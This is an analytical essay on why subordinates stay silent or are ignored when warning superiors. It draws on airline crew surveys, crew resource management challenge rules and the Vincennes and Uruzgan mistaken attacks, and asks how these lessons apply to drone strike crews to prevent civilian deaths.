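- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the speaker.

An employee in an office may be sensible to wait for solid evidence and then raise a concern with the manager privately, because there is time to do both. In a strike cell, the evidence may never become solid, and the only useful moment to speak may be in front of everyone.

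### What airline crews say, and what they said before crashes

The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior reluctant to correct a senior. Airlines have tried for decades to flatten it through crew resource management, training in how crews communicate and share work. Yet *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline, who reported staying silent in half the situations in which they could have spoken up. They rated how often they spoke up from 0 (never) to 100 (always) and gave their reasons for staying silent on one remembered occasion. *Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog compilation on aviation safety, gives the figures by role.

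| Role | People | Speaking up (0–100) | Feared damaging a relationship | Thought it futile | Feared punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| First officer | 334 | 31 | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Purser (head of cabin crew) | 307 | 28 | 15% | 23% | 67% |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | 42% | 51% | 81% |

Captains, who have the least to fear, spoke up the most, but flight attendants spoke up about twice as often as the pursers above them, so silence does not simply increase as rank falls. This may be because an attendant can tell the purser, who works in the same cabin, while the purser has to interrupt the pilots. Seventy percent of pursers cited a conflict between efficiency and safety as a reason for staying silent, and 41 percent cited time pressure. Whoever relays an analyst's doubt to the commander of a strike cell is in much the same position as a purser.

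First officers' answers also suggest that concentrating on punishment is a mistake. They were among the least likely to speak up, but fewer than a quarter of them gave fear of punishment as a reason. More of them worried about spoiling a working relationship or thought that speaking up would be useless, and a commander's promise not to punish anyone addresses neither concern.

These answers rely on memory, and people may misremember whether they stayed silent and why. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) instead uses transcripts, mostly from cockpit recorders, of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody in the flight crew had raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents.

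That seems to contradict the survey, but the two measure different things. The same is true of an American investigation, cited in *Assertiveness and Responsiveness in Teams; Essential for Mission Command* (van Ginkel, de Jong and colleagues, 2014), which found that the first officer had failed to monitor and challenge the captain in over 80 percent of the major airline accidents it examined. Noort and colleagues counted a crew as having spoken up if anyone mentioned any danger at any point, so a crew would count even if the first officer mentioned the weather but kept quiet about the captain's mistake.

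Danger to the speaker may also explain part of the difference. Noort and colleagues expected crews to speak up more in real emergencies than in simulations, because fear for one's life outweighs fear of the social consequences. A first officer who stays silent may die in the crash, but a drone's sensor operator is physically safe even if the figure on the screen is a child. Because the operator lacks this motive to speak up, the survey may be a better guide to a strike cell than the crash transcripts are.

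The transcripts also show that warnings were often ineffective. On Kalitta 808, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed, but the rest of the crew ignored him while they concentrated on finding a strobe light for the landing. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Most responses to warnings were favorable, but 33 accidents involved repeated poor listening, and crews listened to juniors less than to captains. Juniors also raised fewer hazards where crews listened poorly, although listening explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how much they spoke up.

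The speaker's standing can matter even when two people report the same thing. Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight on which mislabeled chemicals were reacting in the cargo compartment. A flight attendant kept reporting that conditions in the cabin were getting worse, and the floor began to soften from the heat, but neither pilot took her reports seriously. The captain did not begin to acknowledge that the problem might be more than fumes until an off-duty first officer on board confirmed her reports.

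### Rank in a military cockpit

Military crews have a steeper formal hierarchy than airline crews, but researchers have studied them less. Van Ginkel and colleagues collected questionnaires after 67 simulator flights by two-person naval helicopter crews. The 66 participants were officers from five European countries, ranging from ensign to commander. One officer flew the aircraft, and the other, called the observer in the study, usually ran the mission. Each rated how assertive and responsive the other had been, then judged the crew's ability to perform.

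Observers seemed less assertive when the pilot's rank was higher. The correlation was weak (−0.24) and rests on the pilots' own ratings, so senior pilots may have noticed less of what observers told them. The difference between the two ranks had no separate effect. If that result holds elsewhere, pairing a colonel with a major rather than a sergeant may not be enough to get the colonel challenged.

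Responsiveness was related to the crew's confidence in itself in all four comparisons, but assertiveness was related to it in only one. The Dutch navy had trained juniors to speak up, but its trainers noticed that seniors often thought they had listened when the junior felt they had not. After the study, the navy emphasized responsiveness more in its training.

The study included no enlisted personnel, so it did not test the relationship between a sergeant and a colonel. The crews also judged themselves, and a crew can be confident and responsive but still wrong, especially if both members have misread the same picture.

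### Does a safe climate produce better decisions?

The argument for psychological safety is that people who feel safe say more, so their leaders learn more and make better decisions. Edmondson's results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it, because teams may come to feel safe because they perform well. A general good mood can also raise both ratings when the same people rate their team's climate and their behavior. In her study, psychological safety explained 63 percent of the variation in learning behavior when members rated themselves, but only 35 percent when outsiders rated them.

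Still, 35 percent is a strong result, and a good mood among the members can't easily explain what outsiders saw. Experiments also support the first link. Noort and colleagues report that in laboratory and simulator studies, people speak up more often or sooner if leaders encourage them and use inclusive language. The later links have less support. None of these studies counted correct and incorrect decisions, which someone approving a strike would want to know.

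Even if subordinates speak up more, decisions may not improve if leaders ignore them, which is a good reason to train listeners as well as speakers. In the accident transcripts, listening improved after crew resource management appeared around 1981. This suggests that training can help, although much else in aviation changed over those decades. Speaking up declined over the same period, but the transcripts come only from accidents, so they leave out every flight on which a warning prevented one. Perhaps the flights that still crash are increasingly those on which nobody spoke clearly enough.

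More recent evidence comes from hospitals. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators in which 32 percent said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 percent in 2005. The apparent improvement is large, but the data are again self-reported, and the training company Crucial Learning co-sponsored both surveys.

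The objection to dissent most specific to armed forces is that combat requires obedience. Soldiers who debate every order under fire will get each other killed, and rank quickly settles who decides. A commander may reasonably fear that a unit used to questioning him in the strike cell will hesitate when he needs it to move.

Obedience, however, concerns what people do after a decision, while a warning gives the commander information before it. The Dutch navy practices mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and gives juniors considerable freedom in how to achieve it. This works only if they report what they see. The distinction between obeying and warning is less clear in dynamic targeting, where there may be only seconds to decide and every doubt delays the strike. A commander can limit discussion to facts relevant to the target, but cannot know in advance who will have them.

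### A sergeant who is half sure

Suppose a sergeant is watching a drone's video feed. The colonel has approved a strike on a man in a courtyard and is waiting for the crew to fire. A second, smaller figure appears. The sergeant thinks it is about equally likely to be a child or a crouching man. Analysts watching a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, had a similar doubt in 2010.

Suppose, using invented numbers in the earlier formula, that preventing a child's death is worth 100 to her, the penalty for speaking is 20, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the colonel will hold fire if she is right. If she were certain, speaking would be worth 1 × 0.3 × 100 = 30, and she would speak. If she were half sure, it would be worth 15, and she would stay silent. Even half sure, she would speak if a safer climate halved the penalty to 10, or if the colonel were known to hold fire 60 percent of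 the time, which would raise the value to 30. Climate therefore matters most for people who are unsure, since those who are certain may speak anyway.

This calculation is a guess at how she might behave, and a poor guide to what she should do. She would suffer for speaking up, but the child would suffer if she didn't. Her silence would also mislead the colonel, who may assume that everyone watching sees only men.

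The subordinate should report that the figure may be a child, even if she can't establish it. The colonel has to decide whether an even chance of killing a child is acceptable, and he can't do that unless he knows about it. She can use a phrase as short as "possible child", and aircrews practice set wordings for such moments. Reporting the doubt isn't disobedience, because the colonel can still order the strike.

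If the sergeant gives a warning, the man in the courtyard may leave while the crew looks again. The colonel also has to respond well when the figure turns out to be a crouching man, because everyone in the cell will remember how he treated her. He should expect this to happen often, since a sergeant who speaks up whenever she is half sure will be wrong about half the time.

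## Challenge rules in aircrews and strike crews

Aircrews practice what to say when a colleague is making a mistake, and what to do if the colleague ignores them. This practice is central to crew resource management (CRM) training, which grew out of two accidents in the late 1970s. In both, a junior crew member voiced a justified worry, but the captain carried on.

### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on the runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. The KLM captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, had begun his takeoff without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway.

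The KLM captain had already advanced the throttles once, and stopped when his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The controller then gave them a route to fly after takeoff but did not clear them to take off, and the captain started down the runway. This time the first officer did not object. Two radio messages that would have revealed the danger, one from the controller and one from Pan Am, overlapped and were partly inaudible. The KLM flight engineer heard enough to ask, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain emphatically said yes. Nobody pressed the point, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later. Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige may have kept the other two quiet.

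On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. When the captain planned on another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer told him that this would run them really low on fuel, but did not say that the engines would stop. The engines did stop, and ten people died in the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain for neglecting the fuel and his crew's warnings about it. It also found that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or failed to make that clear to him.

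After the Portland crash, the board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew members and a more participative style for captains, and United began a course in 1981. Many airline pilots had come from the armed forces and brought with them a reluctance to question orders. The first courses tried to offset that habit, according to *Medical Teamwork and Patient Safety*, a review published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The armed forces later adopted the training themselves.

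### From a hint to taking over

Crews learn to strengthen a warning in steps, a technique known as graded assertion. The invented examples below show how a first officer might warn a captain whose aircraft is low on fuel, and how a drone's sensor operator might warn a pilot who is about to fire.

| Step | Short of fuel | Small figure near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "How are we doing for fuel?" | "Is that someone by the wall?" |
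| Concern | "I'm worried. We have about 15 minutes left." | "I'm worried. The one by the wall could be a child." |
| Direct challenge | "Captain, turn for the airport now or we'll lose the engines." | "Possible child. Hold fire until we know." |
| Taking over | "I have control," while turning towards the runway | Usually no equivalent |

The junior does not have to start at the bottom of the scale. A hint is polite and may be enough if there is fuel for another hour, but with ten seconds left the junior should go straight to the direct challenge. The flight engineer at Tenerife never got beyond a hint, and the one at Portland stopped at a concern.

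Linguists call this softening "mitigated speech". In a 1988 study of cockpit conversations, Charlotte Linde found that subordinates softened what they said more than captains did, and that softened proposals were more likely to fail. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu later asked airline pilots how they would get a colleague to correct a problem. Captains tended to give orders and first officers tended to hint, but pilots of both ranks preferred something in between, such as "we need to turn now" with a reason attached. A junior crew member can therefore challenge a captain by naming the problem and the action needed, without giving a blunt order.

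The two-challenge rule sets the point at which a junior should stop talking and act. AHRQ's *Tool*, a short guide for health workers, describes a version that came from the airlines. Someone whose first warning gets no satisfactory answer must voice it at least once more. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the challenger must take stronger action, going up the chain of command if necessary. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern.

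In the guide's example, an aide tells a colleague serving dinner that the resident needs soft food. He replies that her menu card is marked "regular diet". The aide explains that the resident has just had a tooth out and that the nurse ordered soft food, and the colleague takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. The card was out of date, as a target folder can be. The second challenge worked because it added a reason and because the meal could be delayed while he checked, which may not be possible with a strike.

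US Army helicopter crews learn a stricter version, in which one pilot takes the controls if the other fails to respond to two challenges in a row. This works when a pilot has frozen or become fixated. It would not have helped at Tenerife, where the captain responded confidently but was wrong. The health-care version would have applied, because it depends on whether the response resolves the challenger's concern.

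### Which errors crews let pass

NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor, including the one at Portland. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to catch or challenge a colleague's error. These 70 failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70 cases, the board had named the missed or unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

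Crews challenged procedural errors far more reliably than errors in tactical decisions. They failed to challenge only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item, but 28 of 51 tactical errors, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB suggests that procedural errors are easier to challenge because a captain who has forgotten a switch can hardly argue about it, whereas questioning his judgment may look like an attack on his authority. It also suggests that crews were slower to object because 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors were failures to act. In such cases, no particular moment calls for an objection, and a first officer can keep hoping that the captain will correct the error.

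Wrong strikes often happen in the same way. The commander has approved the target, and the crew makes the mistake of continuing with the plan. The strike cell followed Ahmadi's car in Kabul for eight hours, and throughout that time its members could put off raising an objection.

The board could not tell whether the silent crew members had noticed the error, which matters for training because lessons in assertiveness help only those who had. Challenges were missing from most of the accidents in the study, but like the crash transcripts, it leaves out the flights that a challenge saved, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often crews fail to make them.

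### Better attitudes, better behavior, fewer crashes?

CRM training might change what crews believe, how they behave in a simulator, how they behave in the air, and how often they crash, but there is less evidence for each of these effects than for the one before it.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, but could not establish an effect on safety. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a smaller effect on knowledge. Research cited by the NTSB found that attitudes tend to return to their former levels without recurrent training.

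Fewer accidents would be the best evidence that the training works, but crashes are too rare to show a change quickly. The board's 37 accidents come to about three a year. If training prevented a third of them, the expected number would fall to two. Even without training, however, an industry that expects three a year would have two or fewer in about 42 percent of years by chance. A decade of data would be stronger evidence, but aircraft and their warning systems also improve over that time. AHRQ concedes that nobody had established an effect on accidents, yet considers it reasonable to infer one from the gains in skill, provided that crews consistently apply their training in flight.

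Aircrews do not always follow these rules. GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found that pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them. In about 15 of those, the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management (CRM). In a later safety board presentation, *Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*, Sumwalt called the failure to catch colleagues' errors "The Problem that Never Went Away".

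The evidence from combat flying is weaker still. *A Combat Mission Team Performance Model* (Silverman, Spiker and colleagues, 1997) found little evidence directly linking good crew coordination to good mission performance. One exception was a 1962 study in which B-52 crews with better communication patterns navigated and bombed more accurately. But accuracy there meant hitting the assigned target, so a crew could score well even if that target was the wrong one.

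### What bomber and drone crews must already do

The U.S. Air Force's *Cockpit/Crew Resource Management and Threat & Error Management Program* (2021) requires aircrew to train in crew resource management. Instructors teach assertiveness, persistence and "legitimate avenues/methods of dissent", and explain how rank can hinder communication. Evaluators assess these skills when they test crews. The program's stated goals include civilian safety and combat effectiveness. Commands may not use its data to punish anyone.

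A 2023 supplement for the command that runs the bombers and nuclear missiles requires refresher training every two years. Crew members who miss it cannot fly or stand alert until they complete it or get a waiver. The supplement's debriefing guide lists "assertive" as a mark of good coordination and "ridicules", "overreacts" and "accepts error" as marks of bad coordination. An evaluator can therefore fault a senior officer who responds harshly to a warning as well as a junior crew member who never gives one.

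The Air Force defines a crew broadly enough to include any of its people who routinely work together on a mission. But the supplement's list of crew members, which runs from pilots and missile crews to flight surgeons, doesn't name intelligence analysts, lawyers or the commanders who approve strikes. Analysts and lawyers, whose doubts are among those that matter most in targeting, may therefore never attend the class, and the commanders who have to hear those doubts may not either.

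Under U.S. Air Force training rules, the same program applies to crews of the MQ-9 Reaper, the service's main armed drone. A pilot flies the aircraft while a sensor operator works its camera and targeting laser. The Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) gives the sensor operator precise duties during a landing. For example, if the aircraft is below 200 feet and descending steadily at more than 1,200 feet per minute, the sensor operator must call for the pilot to abandon the landing, then check that the pilot has set the controls to climb.

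The manual is much less precise about attacks. The crew must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon and follow the rules of engagement. But the chapter on attacks includes no standard call for the sensor operator to question the identification, and it sets no response for the pilot. The crew's tactics manuals, one of which is secret, may include both. A sensor operator who doubts the identification also can't take over the aircraft, as a copilot can. According to the manual, even instructors lack immediate access to a set of controls. The sensor operator controls the laser that guides some weapons, but the chapter on attacks gives the operator no right to turn it away from a target that the pilot wants to hit.

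Crews could fill part of this gap themselves. The manual's sample mission briefing already includes the sensor operator's calls and the options for aborting an attack. Crews could use a minute of that briefing to agree that if someone says "possible child," the attack stops until the pilot has answered.

### Does the argument carry over to strikes?

The argument for using cockpit rules in targeting rests on four premises:

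- Someone in the crew often notices a fatal error in time, but says nothing or says it too weakly.
- Training and set rules make the warning clearer and the senior likelier to heed it.
- Clear warnings that seniors heed prevent accidents.
- A strike crew is similar enough to a cockpit crew for the same to be true of wrong strikes.

The crash transcripts that Noort and colleagues studied offer decent support for the claim that someone in the crew notices a hazard, though the hazard a crew mentioned was not necessarily the one that killed them. The evidence on strikes comes from a handful of investigations, such as the one into the Predator drone crew over Uruzgan in 2010. A strike crew also has no warning to give if all its members misread the same video.

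Training seems to make warnings clearer, at least for a while and in simulators. Heeding a warning plausibly prevents crashes, though statistics can't prove it. For example, a captain warned about low fuel can land before it runs out. In a strike, heeding a warning may let a real attacker escape, so the commander cannot assume that doing so is always safer.

The argument for applying aircrew challenge rules to strike crews is weakest where it assumes that the two crews are alike. In an aircraft, shared danger pushes the first officer to speak up and gives the captain a reason to listen. In a drone strike, the officer in charge lacks that reason and may be more afraid of what will happen to his own troops if he holds fire.

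Cockpit crews also tend to agree on what counts as an error, and a gauge shows them how much fuel is left. A sensor operator has no instrument that shows whether someone is a civilian, so two competent people can watch the same man load the same containers and disagree about what he is doing. Airlines can learn from their crashes because everyone knows when one has happened, but a strike crew may not find out who was right until weeks after the strike, as in Kabul, if ever.

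A cockpit rule suits an MQ-9's pilot and sensor operator because they work side by side. The analysts and the commander are often somewhere else, and much of what they tell the crew may arrive as text. The Air Force manual accepts internet chat as an alternative to radio. A typed warning cannot convey alarm through tone of voice, and a pilot who is watching the video may not read it in time. But typed messages cannot drown each other out, as the radio calls did at Tenerife, and they leave a record that the analyst sent a warning.

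A two-challenge rule for chat would need a time limit, because silence may only mean that the reader is busy. If each message gets 15 seconds, two take half a minute, and the weapon may be in the air by then. Typing the first challenge and making the second by voice would be better.

Some existing rules could discourage challenges. To limit distracting chatter, MQ-9 crews must restrict their talk to "flight-critical information" during critical phases of flight, which include the period from maneuvering for an attack to the weapon's impact. Any pilot would want to know about a child in the courtyard, but a sensor operator who is only half sure of seeing one may decide that a hunch does not qualify as flight-critical.

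Crews also change over during long missions. Outgoing crew members must tell their replacements about unusual situations, but they may sum up a doubt that took ten minutes to form in a few words, and the newcomer may barely know the pilot. Of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, 11 happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together. The board had no comparison with ordinary flights, so this does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the accidents, but it is a reason to agree on the wording of challenges beforehand.

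Cockpit rules should carry over fairly well to the pilot and sensor operator, but less well to an analyst typing a doubt to a commander in another building. The decision to strike is often made or reversed in that exchange.

### The process guardian

*Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), an Australian proposal for that larger group, recommends adding a "process guardian" to a joint operations center, the headquarters room that runs operations for several services. The role originated in incident management for the Australian dairy industry.

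The book accompanies a course that teaches Australian Air Force intelligence staff to recognize when a decision is going wrong and to step in. According to its foreword, the lowest-ranking person in the room may know the most about a particular sensor or situation. The first students were therefore new entrants, and their instructors deliberately did not grade them. The US Air Force does grade its crews. Grades make people take a skill seriously, but graded students may concentrate on looking assertive for the examiner.

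A process guardian would monitor how the group reaches a decision, without having to argue for or against the target. A devil's advocate might argue that the suspect is an electrician, while a guardian could ask whether anyone has checked the no-strike list since the suspect moved, or whether the analyst who typed a doubt ten minutes ago has received an answer. Such questions take less courage and less knowledge of the target. They also let the guardian challenge a missed step instead of a superior's judgment, and airline crews were much better at challenging missed steps.

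The guardian can confirm that every step of a process was completed and still miss an error, for example when every check relies on the same outdated record. Others in the room may also start leaving the warnings to the guardian. Maclean's book includes a disclaimer that its views are not official policy. If anyone has tried the role in a working operations center, the results are not public.

The guardian's effectiveness would depend largely on having the power to pause a strike until someone answered the question. A guardian who could only ask could be dismissed in a moment, as the captain at Tenerife dismissed his flight engineer.

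## Overridden warnings aboard the Vincennes and over Uruzgan

American investigators have reconstructed two mistaken attacks in enough detail to trace individual warnings from the people who raised them towards the commanders who could have held fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after it took off. In February 2010 American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians through Uruzgan, Afghanistan, after a drone crew and others had watched them for hours.

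### Seven minutes over the Gulf

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One group of them had fired at the ship's helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters used the same airport, and the ship was near the middle of the airliner's normal corridor.

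Captain Will Rogers directed the fight from the combat information center, a dark room where some of the crew tracked boats and others tracked aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the recording with the crew's testimony. The times below are in GMT and the distances are in nautical miles.

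| Time | Aircraft's position in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
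| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Rogers's air-defense adviser hears repeated reports that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet, 12 miles | Rogers turns the firing key; 38 seconds later a missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Everyone on board died.

The F-14 report probably came from equipment set to read the wrong area. Aircraft transponders answer a radar signal with a code, and the supervisor's equipment read replies from one area at a time. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and it briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because of the darkness, a time zone change and the late departure, according to the Naval History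 and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

At 06:51 one officer, who had watched the aircraft slowly climb, jumped up and called out to Rogers and his air-defense adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and Rogers fired two to three minutes later.

Meanwhile, a petty officer whose job was to pass on information about aircraft had become certain that this one was attacking. He reported on it in every gap on a crowded internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The air-defense adviser told Rogers that the aircraft was diving towards the ship at increasing speed. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, wrote that a glance at the console in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that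 he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.

Nobody can replay those reports, because the investigators' list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one. Several witnesses remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch. The airliner had climbed past that height about two minutes before Rogers fired and fell back through it about half a minute after the missile hit, so some of them may have remembered a real descent as happening earlier than it did. Fogarty also suggested that the petty officer might have called out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, so "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like a dive.

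### Doubts aboard the Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. At 06:51 one of its crew read the transponder code and judged the aircraft to be a Haj flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Another crew member said they had both told the ship's tactical action officer, but the officer did not recall hearing it. An observer described yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

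The captain, Commander David Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat. It was at 11,000 feet, would not pass dangerously close to his ship and was emitting no radar signals, and he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west. Fogarty's timeline includes no message from Carlson questioning the Vincennes's judgment.

Carlson may not have recognized the aircraft as an airliner. His reasons for thinking it posed no danger to the Sides would also have applied to a fighter, and it could still have been heading for the Vincennes. But he had noted its altitude, and he could have contradicted the reports of a dive by passing that on. That would have meant correcting a more senior officer who had a more capable radar and had taken tactical command of the Sides only two minutes earlier.

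### Children in the convoy

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod. Intercepted radio talk suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed two vehicles, later joined by a third. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat channel. The crew passed information by radio to an air controller beside the ground commander, an Army captain with the authority to order a strike.

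The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) made the crew's conversation public. Geographer Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, presents the conversation alongside the interviews that Major General Timothy McHale conducted for the official inquiry.

At 05:36 local time the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and at 05:38 they reported two. The drone's sensor operator did not believe children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners should have written "possible child", then told the controller there were "two possible children". The word "possible" did not appear in the screeners' messages as read into the inquiry's record, although the sergeant who read them out insisted that every sighting had been only "possible" before the attack. At 05:41 the pilot, without having asked the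 screeners, reported a potential use of human shields after seeing what looked like a scuffle in a truck.

About two hours later the screeners counted 21 military-age males, two possible children and no females, missing the women in the convoy. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without checking with the screeners in Florida, the sensor operator suggested that they were about 12, and the pilot reported "early teens". The screeners accepted this and then reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The screeners had helped to weaken their own warning, which by now described one more possible fighter.

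The vehicles had turned west, away from Khod, after two American jets flew over. The crew and the controller wondered whether the vehicles were moving around the village to attack from the side. At 07:10 the lead screener wrote that they seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking". The crew member reading the chat dismissed both messages, and nobody passed them to the controller. The pilot later said that assuming a flanking move had been the safest choice for the troops on the ground.

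Staff at the Special Forces command post in Kandahar were watching the same video. The post's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, arrived shortly after 08:00 and advised that he saw no hostile act or intent. He reasoned that anyone recognizable as a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. The post's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them.

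The ground commander did not know about this plan. New intercepts had convinced him that the Taliban were surrounding his men, and he cleared an attack by the helicopters already assigned to him. He said he had reported this to Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30. McHale could not confirm it because the transcripts of such reports stopped at 06:50. The officer running the command post said he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

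The helicopter crews ceased fire when they saw bright clothing among the passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The death toll is disputed. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The antiwar writer David Swanson attributes the figure of 23 to survivors and gives the American military's count as 15 or 16.

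### Where each warning failed

The table assesses both cases against the five conditions for a useful objection. The approval authority was Rogers aboard the Vincennes and the ground commander in the Uruzgan strike.

| Warning | Noticed | Spoken | Reached the approval authority | In time | Heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible airliner (Vincennes officer) | Yes | Once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Haj flight (Sides crew) | Yes | Yes, by their account | No | – | – |
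| No threat (captain of the Sides) | Partly | Not to the Vincennes | No | – | – |
| Children (screeners) | Yes | Yes | In a weaker form | Yes, by about three hours | No |
| Too far away to be flanking (lead screener) | Yes | Twice | No | – | – |
| No hostile intent (lawyer) | Yes | Yes | No, only his own commander | No | By his own commander |

Carlson was the only one who kept his doubt from the people who needed it by staying silent. Most of the others spoke up, but someone between them and the approval authority dropped or weakened what they said. Training people to speak up would have made little difference in the case of the lead screener, who had already spoken up twice.

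The table omits the descent reports aboard the Vincennes because nobody challenged them. Several people could have checked them against the altitude shown on a console, so either the first or the second condition was not met.

### Rank, time, screens and wording

Rank explains less of this than one might expect. The officer on the Vincennes spoke directly to his captain, and the false reports of a dive came from a petty officer whose superiors believed him. Investigators thought the petty officer had taken a leading role because he considered the officer in charge of the ship's air-defense consoles weak and inexperienced.

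Rank may have mattered more in Kandahar, where the inexperienced captain on the night shift watched events without waking a senior officer. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised that the lead screener was a civilian contractor. Her civilian status may have made her easier to ignore, but even a colonel in her position would have had no direct line to the ground commander.

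Lack of time is a good explanation for the failure to heed warnings aboard the Vincennes. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He wanted to fire before the aircraft got much closer than 10 miles, since an Iranian Maverick missile had a range of about 13 miles. In Uruzgan, however, the warning about children went unheeded even though there were about three hours to act on it.

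Part of the urgency in Uruzgan was also mistaken. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated three hours. At 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton, Petit's superior, called to press for a strike, believing the vehicles were getting closer to Khod. But a sergeant in Kandahar measured the distance at 12.8 kilometers, more than twice what it had been when the drone first found them.

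The displays were poor in both cases. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, and the drone was filming from about 14,000 feet, much of the time in infrared. Yet the screeners saw children in the same video where the drone crew saw none, and the Sides's crew had similar information about the aircraft and thought it was an airliner. Better screens would have made the errors easier to catch, but poor displays cannot explain why two groups drew opposite conclusions from much the same data.

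Ambiguous wording did harm in different ways. Aboard the Vincennes, "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) was a hint, the lowest step of graded assertion. It gave no reason, requested no action, and competed with an alarm that somebody kept repeating. Over Uruzgan, "children" was clear until the crew weakened it. Vague threat words also did harm because they sounded like observations. "Flanking" describes an enemy's intention, but all anyone could see was three vehicles driving west.

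### Expectation and perception

In both cases, the people who read the evidence better were less involved in the expected battle. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the screeners were not in radio contact with soldiers who thought they were about to be surrounded. The Predator crew was no closer to Khod than the screeners were, but it spent the night talking to the controller beside the ground commander. These are only two cases, and people study them because the outsiders were right. Still, they suggest that the readings differed more because of expectations than because of distance or equipment.

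Navy medical experts who advised Fogarty called the process "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The main errors aboard the Vincennes in the last minutes made the aircraft look lower, faster or more like a fighter. Ordinary confusion should also have produced errors that made it look safer than it was. The Predator crew likewise took prayers at dawn as a sign of the Taliban, and the absence of visible weapons as a sign that the men were hiding them.

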